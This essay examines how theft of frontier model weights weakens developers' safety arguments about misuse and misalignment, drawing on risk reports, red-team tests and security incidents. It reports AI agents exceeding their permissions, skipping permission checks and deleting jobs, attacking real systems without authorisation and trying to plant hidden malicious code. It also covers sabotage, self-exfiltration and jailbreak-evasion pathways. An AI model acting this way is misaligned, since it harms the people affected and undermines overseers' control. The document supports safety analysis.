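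In August, Anthropic stated that no frontier developer, itself included, can keep out states and sophisticated insiders. This admission is more credible than a boast would be, because Anthropic gains nothing commercially from it. The evidence for the ten controls is weaker because it depends on Anthropic's word. Anthropic has a trust with the authority to request an outside review of the company's report, but the blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one when the report came out. The report formally covers only the period up to 15 July.

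Outsiders who do get access tend to find vulnerabilities. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own internal use of AI. They found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had fixed by August. The test covered monitoring rather than weight security, so it provides no direct evidence about RAND's level, but it does suggest that an assessor without access would have missed a good deal.

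The August report also describes an incident that bears on how quickly Anthropic would notice a theft. An employee whose AI use was not logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic discovered the unmonitored agents because of the deletions, and a careful thief would avoid doing anything so conspicuous. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its after-the-fact monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

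### OpenAI, Meta and other developers

Most of the detail about OpenAI and Meta concerns protection against spies and control of visitors rather than server security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises another Financial Times article, from 24 November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles. It keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Aristedes Mahairas, its head of corporate security since August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the NSA. The company told the newspaper that it treats the protection of its technology, data and people as a matter of national importance.

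Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited people from the US intelligence community to watch for risks among its staff. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice a deputy director of the CIA.

These are sensible steps against the human and physical routes to the weights, which make up 12 of RAND's 38 attack vectors. They also show that the companies now take the threat from foreign intelligence services seriously. But they do not establish how secure the weights are, so an assessor could not use this information to place OpenAI or Meta on RAND's scale. A turnstile does not protect against a flaw in a cloud provider's software, and hiring a former FBI agent does not establish how many independent barriers a hacker would have to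 get through to reach the weights.

The accounts of the December report give security levels only for OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's statement about frontier developers in general would also cover Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They would have to be doing something very unusual to be exceptions, since RAND thought in 2024 that the means of reaching SL5 did not yet exist. But Anthropic cannot inspect its competitors' systems, so its statement about them is an informed opinion, and it does not distinguish a company at SL3 from one at SL1.

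The leading Chinese developers publish the weights of most of their known frontier models, so the question of whether they can keep weights secure applies only to models they keep closed, including new ones in the months before release.

### What the known incidents show

In the best-documented recent breach at a frontier developer, contractors at data-labelling companies gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but not to its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip, that the route had been open for several weeks, and that Mythos Preview ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.

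The Week's *AI arms race* describes what appears to be the same incident, quoting Anthropic's confirmation that a group of users had gained "unauthorised access" through "one of our third-party vendor environments". The protection at a supplier failed. The ten controls on weights seem to have played no part in the failure, because the contractors never came close to accessing the weights. Anthropic's quick response shows that it can act fast once it knows about a problem, but not that it would discover a theft without being told. A tip about stolen weights would arrive only after the thief had them.

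In September, Rao (2026) reported in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that someone had used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI's ChatGPT as part of a bug-hunting programme. Such programmes exist to find flaws before criminals do, so this was not a theft. It is a small piece of evidence that the customer-facing service, which connects the model to the internet, still had flaws that a person with AI help could find.

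Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that it has been, and expects to remain, a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities", and warned that states and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. Some people who apply for jobs under false names want a salary rather than secrets, so the filing does not show how many were after weights. Constantin's article also mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room. Both the false applications and the listening device fit RAND's view that a thief may go through people and buildings instead of software.

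The clearest criminal case against an employee is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged him with stealing trade secrets about the chips and software that Google uses to train large AI models. They said he had copied hundreds of confidential files to a personal account over about a year while secretly working with companies in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Ding took documents rather than weights, and a limit on outgoing data that would stop a file of several terabytes would barely affect files that small. But the case shows that an employee with ordinary access could keep stealing for a long time at a company with a large and experienced security team.

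The known leaks of model weights, from Meta and Mistral, involved copies the developers had already given to others, so nobody needed to break into their servers. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model in early 2023, and someone put them online about a week later. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model. These leaks show that authorised copies are hard to control and that a developer cannot recall a file once it is public, but they are weak evidence about models that never leave a few guarded data centres.

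None of these incidents involved a state stealing closed weights from a developer's own systems, but this is weak evidence that no state has done so, because the public would probably not know. Criminals who steal a model may sell it or boast about it, but an intelligence service would use it quietly. RAND's experts knew of many state attacks that the public did not know about.

Companies can also keep breaches from the public. In July 2024, Cade Metz reported in the New York Times (*A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*) that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but not the public, who learned of the breach more than a year later.

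### Why a fixed level protects less over time

A developer that reached SL3 in 2024 and has changed nothing since would be less secure today, because AI lets the attackers RAND had in mind do more with the same money. When RAND's experts judged which measures would stop ten experienced criminals, such criminals still did most of the work by hand.

Anthropic has described a 2025 espionage campaign in which the attackers used Claude for 80–90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. At its peak the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could match. But it sometimes invented login details or reported public information as secret.

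By a rough calculation, such help could narrow the gap in labour between RAND's classes of attacker. If AI does 80–90% of the work, each person can get through five to ten times as much. Ten criminals working for six months supply 60 person-months, so with this help they could do the work of 300 to 600. RAND defines a standard state operation as 100 people working for a year, or 1,200 person-months. The criminals would then have between a quarter and half of the state's labour, up from a twentieth. They would still lack its budget, legal cover and power to intercept communications. The share of work that an AI does is also a crude guide to how much faster the whole operation goes, since the hardest steps may be left to people. Even so, a company that planned for the original ten would face a much stronger opponent.

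Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026 and finds that they let attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* summarises the report as concluding that state hackers have lost the skill advantage they once had over lone criminals. The cases include a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced tools for exploiting software flaws, and a campaign aligned with Russia that spied on more than 20 organisations. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, its strongest models, so the attackers used weaker ones.

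*The AI Security Landscape*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have also used advanced AI agents in their operations. On the same day as the Financial Times report, the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI-powered tool called Artex to breach several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. Reuters could not verify this report either, and China has historically denied such accusations, according to The Jerusalem Post. If the suspicion is correct, state-linked hackers used AI to get into networks whose owners have long experience of keeping foreign spies out.

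Models can also attempt elaborate attacks without anyone directing them. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran one challenge 122 times with several models. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, models acted autonomously against real targets on the internet in ten of these runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an AI agent tried to insert hidden malicious code into an open-source project.

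These runs do not show that a model could steal a frontier developer's weights. The institute had removed Mythos 5's normal safeguards and given it internet access, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran without its filters against hacking. The agent in the most serious case also picked the wrong target.

They do matter for RAND's estimates of what its weakest attackers can do. In 2024 RAND gave amateurs a low chance of successfully tampering with outside code that a developer uses, and gave nation-states a high one. An amateur who could run such a model without safeguards would now at least be able to try. The main obstacle for an amateur today may be getting the model to help, which depends on its developer's filters and customer checks rather than on the target's security.

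Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, and a developer has early access to its own best model. That could keep a well-run company at SL3, or even move it up, provided it keeps improving its security as attackers improve. In August, however, Anthropic said that protecting weights is getting harder partly because models are gaining capabilities faster than defenses are maturing, so motivated attackers may outpace a company's ability to reliably stop them.

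Frontier models are also becoming more valuable to steal. On 2 December the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, and Faisal points out that an adversary who stole them could in theory unlock large amounts of sensitive Western data. A model that can make such discoveries is worth a top-priority operation. A state that stole a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5 could also run it without safeguards in further operations against the other developers.

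## Arguments that safeguards prevent misuse

A developer can offer the public a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, provided that people who would misuse it cannot get that help. Developers make this argument once they can no longer claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous. Google DeepMind, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, distinguishes safety cases about what a model can't do from safety cases about the measures that restrict what people can do with it. Anthropic has published the fullest real example of the second kind, which concerns known types of chemical and biological weapon.

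### The argument, premise by premise

1. Without safeguards, the model could significantly help people with little expertise cause mass harm.
2. These people would need its help many times, over weeks or months.
3. Refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring make that much help hard to get.
4. Nobody can use the model without facing these safeguards.

Therefore the model adds little risk.

Anthropic tested the first premise by giving people two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25%, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%. Every participant still made critical errors. Because the improvement of about 2.5-fold was close to Anthropic's 2.8-fold threshold, the company decided it could no longer rule out needing stronger protections. Its later models are more capable, and according to *CB Threat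 Models*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, that model has probably crossed the threshold for significant help with known weapons.

Anthropic instead makes an inability argument for its weaker models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. It believes these models would add little risk even if attackers had full access to them, so theft of the models would do little to weaken this argument.

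The second premise is a judgement about how people make weapons. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need answers to dozens of questions, but admits that someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone. The blogger thezvi thinks a single conversation could matter a lot, because a would-be attacker may be stuck on only one or two steps.

The third premise has the best evidence. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge to get past an early version of the company's filters and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, only four succeeded on all eight. Those four needed 50 hours on average, and none took less than about 33. The answers they obtained usually contained less detail than the unprotected model would have given. The filters in Anthropic's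 products may be easier to beat, since they are smaller and Anthropic tuned them to block fewer harmless requests. But as of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no publicly available technique that had reliably beaten them since May 2025.

None of this evidence is relevant to the fourth premise, which again assumes that the developer keeps the weights secure. Someone with a stolen copy doesn't have to spend 50 hours getting past filters, because the copy doesn't include them.

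### How Anthropic deals with theft in its argument

In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic recognises both halves of the argument, describing the purpose of ASL-3 as making its models harder to use for catastrophic harm and protecting their weights.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists eight ways in which an attacker might get sustained help with a weapon, and two of them involve theft. In one, the attacker steals the weights to get a private model without safeguards. In the other, someone else steals them and makes a version without safeguards widely available, which the attacker then uses. Anthropic considers both unlikely because most attackers would find the weights very hard to steal. It adds that the second would require the thief to release the model "without our becoming aware and taking action to shut it down".

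A developer might be able to shut down a website that sells access to a stolen model, at least in a country whose courts cooperate, but it could not recall a file that thousands of people had already downloaded. Anthropic withheld part of its reasoning on this point for public safety, so its full argument may be stronger than the published one. The claim that the weights are hard to steal also excludes states and sophisticated insiders, so the published argument gives no reason to think that either would fail to steal them.

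### What theft does to the estimate of harm

Clymer and colleagues leave weight theft out of their example safety case for misuse safeguards, but their mathematical model makes it possible to work out the effect. They estimate the expected yearly harm from novices as:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time novices are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*. Safeguards reduce *R* only by changing *p*. If a novice makes *Q* requests per day, then *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days on an unprotected model. Safeguards add *E*(*r*), the time the novice spends evading them, so that:

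*p*(with safeguards, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days) = *p*(without safeguards, after *r*/*Q* days)

Suppose a novice needs 100 answers and can use two a day. Without safeguards, this takes 50 days. If evading the safeguards adds 200 days, the novice needs 250, and most novices will give up before then. With a stolen copy that no longer refuses, *E*(*r*) is zero and the novice needs only 50 days again, so the safeguards don't reduce the risk from that person. The effect on total risk depends on how many of the *a* attempts involve someone with access to the copy, which could be one if the thief keeps it private or nearly all if the thief publishes it.

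The paper also simulates a sudden failure, in which someone releases a technique that defeats every safeguard at once. In the example run, the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level. The hypothetical developer has promised to respond within one month and can restrict access to the model as a last resort, so the safety case still holds. A public leak of the weights would at first affect novices in much the same way, but restricting access to the official service would no longer help, so the risk would exceed the acceptable level after three months and stay above it.

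### Safeguards on the server and safeguards in the weights

Whether a safeguard survives theft depends on where it operates.

| Safeguard | Where it operates | After a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the weights | Present in the copy, but removable |
| Removal of dangerous material from training data | In the weights | Gaps in knowledge remain, but further training may fill them |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Developer's servers | Absent |
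| Identity checks, bans and reports to the police | Developer's accounts system | Absent |
| Monitoring for suspicious patterns of requests | Developer's servers | Absent |
| Fixes for newly discovered weaknesses | Developer's servers and later versions of the model | Never reach the copy |

Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't get the developer's filters, which provide most of the protection against misuse. Anthropic's February report notes that people can easily find techniques online that get around the trained refusals of most AI models. Anthropic added filters because refusals were not enough even against ordinary customers. Without the filters, the safety argument relies on a level of protection that Anthropic had already judged inadequate.

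Safeguards on a server can also fail without any theft. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's biology filters did not run on conversations with the contractors who rate and correct the model's answers for training. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says this affected about 133 million exchanges with about 50,000 people, who were vetted only by the companies that employed them. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught.

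This was a serious lapse, but Anthropic had kept transcripts, so it used another model to search them for dangerous requests. Apart from deliberate tests, the search flagged 62 conversations, and Anthropic found no concerning misuse in them. After a theft, a developer has no transcripts to search. It also can't notice a weapons project from a series of requests that each look harmless. Detecting such patterns is one of Anthropic's reasons for wanting to keep customers' data for 30 days.

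### How long built-in safeguards last

Someone who steals a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals, so the developer needs to know how dangerous the model would be without those refusals and after further training.

Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI tested how capable an attacker could make them in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to web browsing, and another in hacking, with practice on security puzzles. Both versions did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below "High" risk in both fields. The biology version was perhaps slightly better at biology than other open-weight models.

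According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the larger model did not reach High even after this training. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level.

Few thieves could retrain a model better than OpenAI could with its own software and staff, although a state might if it had several years. The result is reassuring because gpt-oss had limited abilities to begin with. OpenAI did not find that the model's refusals withstood retraining. The study therefore supports an inability argument for gpt-oss. The same method would probably produce a worrying result for a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic already considers dangerous without its safeguards.

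Removing dangerous material from the training data could protect against a thief for longer than training the model to refuse. A thief can strip out refusals to reach knowledge the model already has, but would have to find any missing material and teach it to the model. Anthropic removed some such data when it trained Claude Opus 4.6, but thinks it plausible that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could effectively undo this by further training. Clymer and colleagues say it is an open question how well removing data works, partly because dangerous knowledge often has legitimate uses too. They describe current methods of erasing knowledge after training as fragile.

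A gap in a model's knowledge should hinder a novice who downloads a leaked copy more than a state with its own biologists. The gap would therefore help most against novices, the people the misuse argument is about, unless the thief restores the missing knowledge before publishing the copy.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic can also limit who has access to a model. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. The organisations were to use it to find and fix flaws in important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a "striking leap" in scores on many tests.

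The argument for this policy is that it gives defenders a head start. If they can fix the worst flaws before attackers have a similar model, the public is safer than if everyone had received the model on the same day. For this to work, Anthropic has to keep the weights secure, but only until defenders have fixed the flaws or comparable models are common. A theft in the first weeks would do the most harm, because most of the flaws would still be unfixed.

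The contractors who obtained a key to Mythos Preview that April broke the restriction, but Anthropic could revoke their access. Someone who stole the weights could have kept searching for flaws throughout the head start, and Anthropic would not have seen what the thief found.

Restricting access to a model also makes its weights more attractive to steal, since an attacker cannot buy access. Limiting access to trustworthy organisations protected the public from criminals who might have signed up as customers, but not from a state able to steal the weights.

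The same weakness applies to Claude Fable 5, since only its filters keep the public from the full hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5. In an early version of the two models' shared system card, Anthropic judged that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That judgment is evidence about what customers can do, not about what someone who stole the weights could do.

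*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* claims that models as capable as Mythos 5, such as the open-weight GLM 5.3, are already freely available. If that is right, a thief would gain little from Mythos 5, but Anthropic's restrictions would also achieve little. A developer cannot consistently argue both that a model is too dangerous to release and that its theft would hardly matter.

### Whether capable thieves gain little

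The best defense of leaving states out of scope is that the states able to steal the weights have the least use for them. A country whose spies can break into a well-guarded company probably also has weapons laboratories, trained scientists and skilled hackers. A model that makes an undergraduate more dangerous would add little to what such a country can already do. Stopping its spies would be very expensive, and the developer might prevent more harm by spending the money on better filters.

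Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy gave this claim, that the risk is small, as the reason for excluding states. By February 2026, the company's stated reason was instead that it had not yet achieved the necessary security, which leaves open how large the risk is.

The defense is fairly persuasive for known biological weapons. thezvi reports that in August Anthropic still believed well-resourced groups would gain little here, and objects that making a task much easier matters even for a group that could already do it. The objection is right, but helping a state improve an existing weapons programme is probably less dangerous than enabling thousands of people to make weapons they otherwise could not.

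But the defense does not cover everyone whom Anthropic excludes. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes an older version of the policy that put "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" outside ASL-3. An employee needs only access to copy the weights. That employee could know as little about making weapons as any customer, and would then gain just as much from the model.

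#### Cyber attack

The claim that states gain little is much weaker for hacking. A state already has good hackers, but their number is limited, and a model that automates most of their work lets each of them attack more targets. State-linked groups have used commercial AI models for their operations even though the developers could monitor them and close their accounts, which suggests that the groups found the models useful enough to justify the risk. With the weights of Mythos 5, a state could work unmonitored and use a stronger model than attackers used in all but one of the cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026.

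Anthropic's risk reports rate four kinds of catastrophic risk, and hacking is not one of them. Anthropic can therefore rate the misuse of its models as low risk without estimating what a state could do with a stolen copy of Mythos 5. thezvi understands the reasoning that cyber attacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them in practice.

#### Novel weapons

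For new kinds of biological weapon, Anthropic's own policy contradicts the defense. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) considers a model that could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a weapons project would otherwise have to recruit. It assumes a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates. It recommends that developers of such a model have security roughly at RAND's SL4, which there would be no reason to do if capable thieves gained little. For known weapons, the policy recommends only precautions against "opportunistic theft".

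In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, so its argument about novel weapons relied on the model's inability. Theft damages this kind of argument less, although the possibility of restoring the removed training data weakens it.

According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated in its August report that a given group has a 1–10% chance of trying to make such a weapon, that an attempt has a 1–10% chance of succeeding, and that the chance of someone then using the weapon is 5–20% per decade. Multiplying the highest values gives 1 in 500 per decade for one group. Anthropic's highest overall estimate was 1 in 50, which would correspond to about ten groups.

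Suppose one of the ten steals a model that raises its chance of success from 10% to 30%. The overall risk rises from 2% to 2.4% per decade. If the thief shared the model with the other nine groups, the risk would rise to 6%. Anthropic expects the damage to be at least ten times that of Covid-19, and it quotes an estimate that the pandemic cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output. At ten times that loss, the increase from 2% to 2.4% would amount to an expected loss of about $550 billion per decade. thezvi thinks several of the inputs to this calculation are too low.

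#### A thief who sells or leaks the copy

The defense assumes that only the thief will use the stolen weights. A state that stole them might pass a copy to an allied armed group, or one of its officials might sell it. If the state's servers were badly protected, a criminal gang could steal the weights from there even if it could not have stolen them from the developer. An insider might publish the weights out of anger or conviction. In each case the model reaches the people the safeguards were meant to stop, who lack laboratories or expertise.

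A state that stole a model's weights would have reasons to keep them from leaking, since a secret copy is more useful than a public one and a leaked model could help its enemies. But whether the copy stays secret depends on the state's interests and competence, which the developer doesn't control. In its policy, Anthropic asks developers to show that individuals and small teams won't become much more dangerous "via theft of model weights". A developer that guards against opportunistic thieves can show this only for copies those thieves would have taken themselves, because a novice could still download the same model if a state stole it and its copy leaked.

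## Arguments that a model is not dangerously misaligned

A developer also has to argue that its model will not cause a catastrophe even if no one misuses it. A misaligned model acts on aims its developer did not intend and would reject. Anthropic has published the most detailed arguments against dangerous misalignment in its own models, in a series of risk reports that began in 2025. Arguments of this kind depend less on filters than the misuse argument does and more on the model's character. That character is stored in the weights, so a thief gets it too, but much of Anthropic's evidence about it may not apply to the stolen copy.

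### How Anthropic builds the argument

Anthropic (2025) set out the first version in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, which METR reviewed. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, that it could not reliably hide what it was doing, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted between conversations, although it might still misbehave in rare situations. As evidence for the second claim, Anthropic cited a test in which the model had to complete a harmful side task unnoticed but kept mentioning the task in its written reasoning.

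Two of these claims are about the model's weakness, which later models were bound to outgrow. In February 2026, Anthropic put its evidence about the goals of Claude Opus 4.6 first and made four claims:

1. Anthropic's current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals. Customers and staff had used similar earlier models widely without seeing warning signs, and the training tasks were too narrow to reward a model much for seeking power.
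2. Anthropic's alignment tests found no such goals in Opus 4.6. The tests included simulated scenarios, examination of the model's internal workings, monitoring of early use, and work by outside testers.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from these tests.
4. Opus 4.6 has limited ability to reason without leaving traces in its written reasoning, or to carry out complex long-term plans. This makes ambitious harm very difficult while Anthropic's monitoring and security are in place.

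Anthropic thinks none of the first three claims is enough on its own. It is also less confident about what it calls context-dependent misalignment, in which a model takes on a dangerous goal only in a narrow range of situations, because testers may not have tried those situations.

Monitoring and security address the remaining risk. Anthropic's staff report odd behaviour, an automated monitor checks at least 10% of most employees' prompts to the company's coding tool, and people review new code before it enters shared systems. Anthropic describes these safeguards as relatively modest. It considers them sufficient because a model would have to misbehave often, or very skilfully, to cause a catastrophe, and the company could withdraw or modify it after a handful of clear attempts.

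Anthropic then applies this reasoning to eight pathways to catastrophe. A model might:

- do safety research badly on purpose;
- sabotage a few important experiments;
- plant flaws in code for later models to exploit;
- poison the training data of its successors;
- copy itself out of the company;
- run a hidden copy of itself inside the company;
- sabotage research at another AI developer;
- distort decisions in a major government.

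The pilot had a ninth pathway, in which the model leaks company secrets to harm its developer. Anthropic was least able to rule that one out, but considered it the furthest removed from direct catastrophe.

The August 2026 report puts the argument in a more formal way. As thezvi explains, Anthropic divides the main part of the risk among three types of misalignment: types it already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears across a broad range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. The risk is then:

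*R* = Σ *p* × *h* × *u*

For each type, *p* is the probability that it occurs, *h* is the expected harm if it does, and *u* is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. thezvi points out that the formula is true by definition and that nobody knows how to measure the terms. It is still useful for tracing the effects of theft, because theft changes each term differently.

### How the rating rose from "very low" to "low"

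| Date | Main models | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |
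| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Low |

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) called Mythos Preview the company's best-aligned model so far but rated the risk higher than before. The model was much more capable and worked more independently, so it could do more damage when it occasionally used concerning methods to get around obstacles. Anthropic had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Even so, the rating remained "very low" into the summer. On 25 June Anthropic corrected a summary that had mistakenly described the risk from Mythos 5 as "low".

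Anthropic raised the rating because disclosures of hacking incidents during tests had made it less certain, although it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reported on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. An outside organisation had set up a test environment incorrectly, which let the models reach the internet. Days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported the unauthorised actions that Mythos 5 had taken in the institute's own tests.

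thezvi agrees that uncertainty alone justifies "low", but objects that Anthropic found its own three incidents only when it reviewed old test runs after trouble at OpenAI. This is a serious objection, because much of the argument infers that dangerous behaviour is absent from the fact that Anthropic has not seen any.

The incidents are also among the few public examples of how these models behave without their safeguards against hacking, which is how they would run on a thief's servers. Anthropic later found the conduct of Mythos 5 the most concerning. The model repeatedly said it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the record to make the situation clearer, it still took offensive actions. This shows that a model can do real damage while working on an assigned task, without having any secret plan. It is not evidence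 of how a stolen copy would behave when doing office work, because a hacking exercise encourages hacking.

Anthropic did not cite weight theft as a reason for changing the rating from "very low" to "low", so the change is not evidence that the new rating accounts for theft.

### Which steps need the custody assumption

In the February sabotage report, Anthropic declined to address "threat models where intentional harmful actions by humans play a central role". The 2025 pilot has the same exclusion, and in April Anthropic also excluded intentional misuse. These exclusions do not clearly cover a state that steals a model to help with its own research and then finds that the model sabotages the work.

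How much of the argument survives in such a case depends on whether the thief changes the weights.

| Step in the argument | If the thief leaves the weights unchanged | If the thief retrains the model |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations based on training methods and earlier models | Still apply | No longer cover the training the thief added |
| Alignment tests | Still apply in situations like those tested | Describe the model before retraining |
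| Inability to hide goals from the tests | Still supports the original results | Irrelevant unless someone repeats the tests |
| Limited hidden reasoning and planning | Limits remain, but help only if someone is watching | Limits may change |
| Monitoring and security | Absent | Absent |

The first three steps depend only on premise 3 of the general pattern, that no one has altered the copy. The last two also depend on premise 2, that the copy runs under the developer's measures. Arguments from monitoring apply only to copies that the developer runs.

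The results of alignment tests also depend on the context in which the model is tested. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August report defines misalignment as a property of a specific computation that a model performs in a given context. A model can therefore be well aligned in the contexts that Anthropic tested and misaligned in another. A thief may use the model for purposes that no one tested, such as planning military operations in a language that the tests barely covered.

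By Anthropic's own rules, its argument would not apply to a stolen copy that had been retrained. In February, Anthropic listed findings that would cast doubt on its conclusions. One was wide use of a newly retrained model without a fresh audit, since "small amounts of finetuning can significantly impact alignment behavior". It exempted only changes that use less than 5% of the computing power of the earlier fine-tuning and that it has good reason to think harmless. Another was use of a new model in a sensitive setting where fewer than 25 technical staff could see what it was doing. A thief might have that many staff watching the model, but Anthropic would learn nothing from them.

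Under the formula, the risk can grow even if the model doesn't change. As an invented example, suppose the chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, *p*, is 1 in 1,000, and Anthropic's safeguards prevent 95% of the resulting harm, so the share they don't prevent, *u*, is 0.05. For a copy that nobody monitors or can shut down, *u* rises to nearly 1, and the same use of the model carries about 20 times the risk. If careless retraining also raises *p* to 1 in 100, the risk is about 200 times the original. A very small risk multiplied by 20 may still be small, but the increase is largest for developers that rely most on their safeguards.

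Theft also changes *h*, and may lower it. A stolen copy on a foreign server has no access to Anthropic's experiments, code or training data, so it cannot sabotage Anthropic's safety research or poison the company's next model. Five of the eight pathways take place mostly inside the company, and for those the argument about Anthropic's own copies still holds after a theft.

A stolen model may, however, commit the same kinds of sabotage inside the thief's organisation. If a state laboratory uses a stolen Claude to develop its own AI, the risk resembles the pathway in which a model undermines research at other AI developers. There, Anthropic relies partly on terms of service that forbid customers to build competing models, and partly on the chance that the people running the model would notice something strange. A thief would ignore the terms. The thief's researchers might well notice clumsy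 sabotage, since they want their experiments to work, but they could not report it to Anthropic without admitting the theft.

Elsewhere in the February report, in a chapter on AI that automates research, Anthropic warns that after a theft, people could deliberately misuse the model, give it "malign goals", or handle it in ways that undermine other safety measures. But none of the eight sabotage pathways starts with people stealing the weights.

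The August report comes closer because it includes deliberately engineered misalignment, such as by poisoning the training data. Anthropic argues that this risk is low because an attacker would have to evade its monitoring and would probably lack a motive. But a thief who retrains a stolen copy does not have to evade any monitoring, and may have an obvious motive in making the model serve its new owner.

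### Theft and self-copying

In the pathway that looks most like theft, the model copies its own weights to an outside server, arranges to run there, and pays for or steals more computing power. Anthropic gives five reasons for thinking that this is unlikely to end in catastrophe, but most of them do not apply to human thieves, so they do not show that the weights are safe.

| Reason | Weight Anthropic gives it | Does it apply to theft by people? |
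|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of internal use would probably reveal the model's plan | Moderate | Only if the thieves use the model to help them |
| The model has no hidden goals that would make it try | Moderate | No, because the thieves have their own goals |
| An escaped model could probably do limited harm | Moderate | Not reliably, because people would be directing it |
| Security measures protect the weights | Weak | Yes |
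| The model would struggle to pay for its own computing power | Weak | No, because the thieves would pay |

Only the security measures apply fully to both escape by the model and theft by outsiders, and Anthropic considers them a weak reason to think Claude won't escape. That is reasonable, because a model that does not want to escape, and would probably give itself away if it tried, may not need strong security to contain it. A foreign intelligence service does want the weights, makes its plans where Anthropic can't read them, and has data centres to run the model. Evidence that Claude lacks the motive or ability to escape is therefore almost irrelevant to whether such a service could steal it.

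thezvi thinks the argument is weak even for self-copying. He is not convinced that Anthropic can reliably stop future models from copying themselves out, and he sees no reason to assume that an escaped Model 2 would do little harm. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, which it describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company is nevertheless not slowing its development work broadly. A decision not to release a model keeps it from customers, but its weights still exist and someone could steal them.

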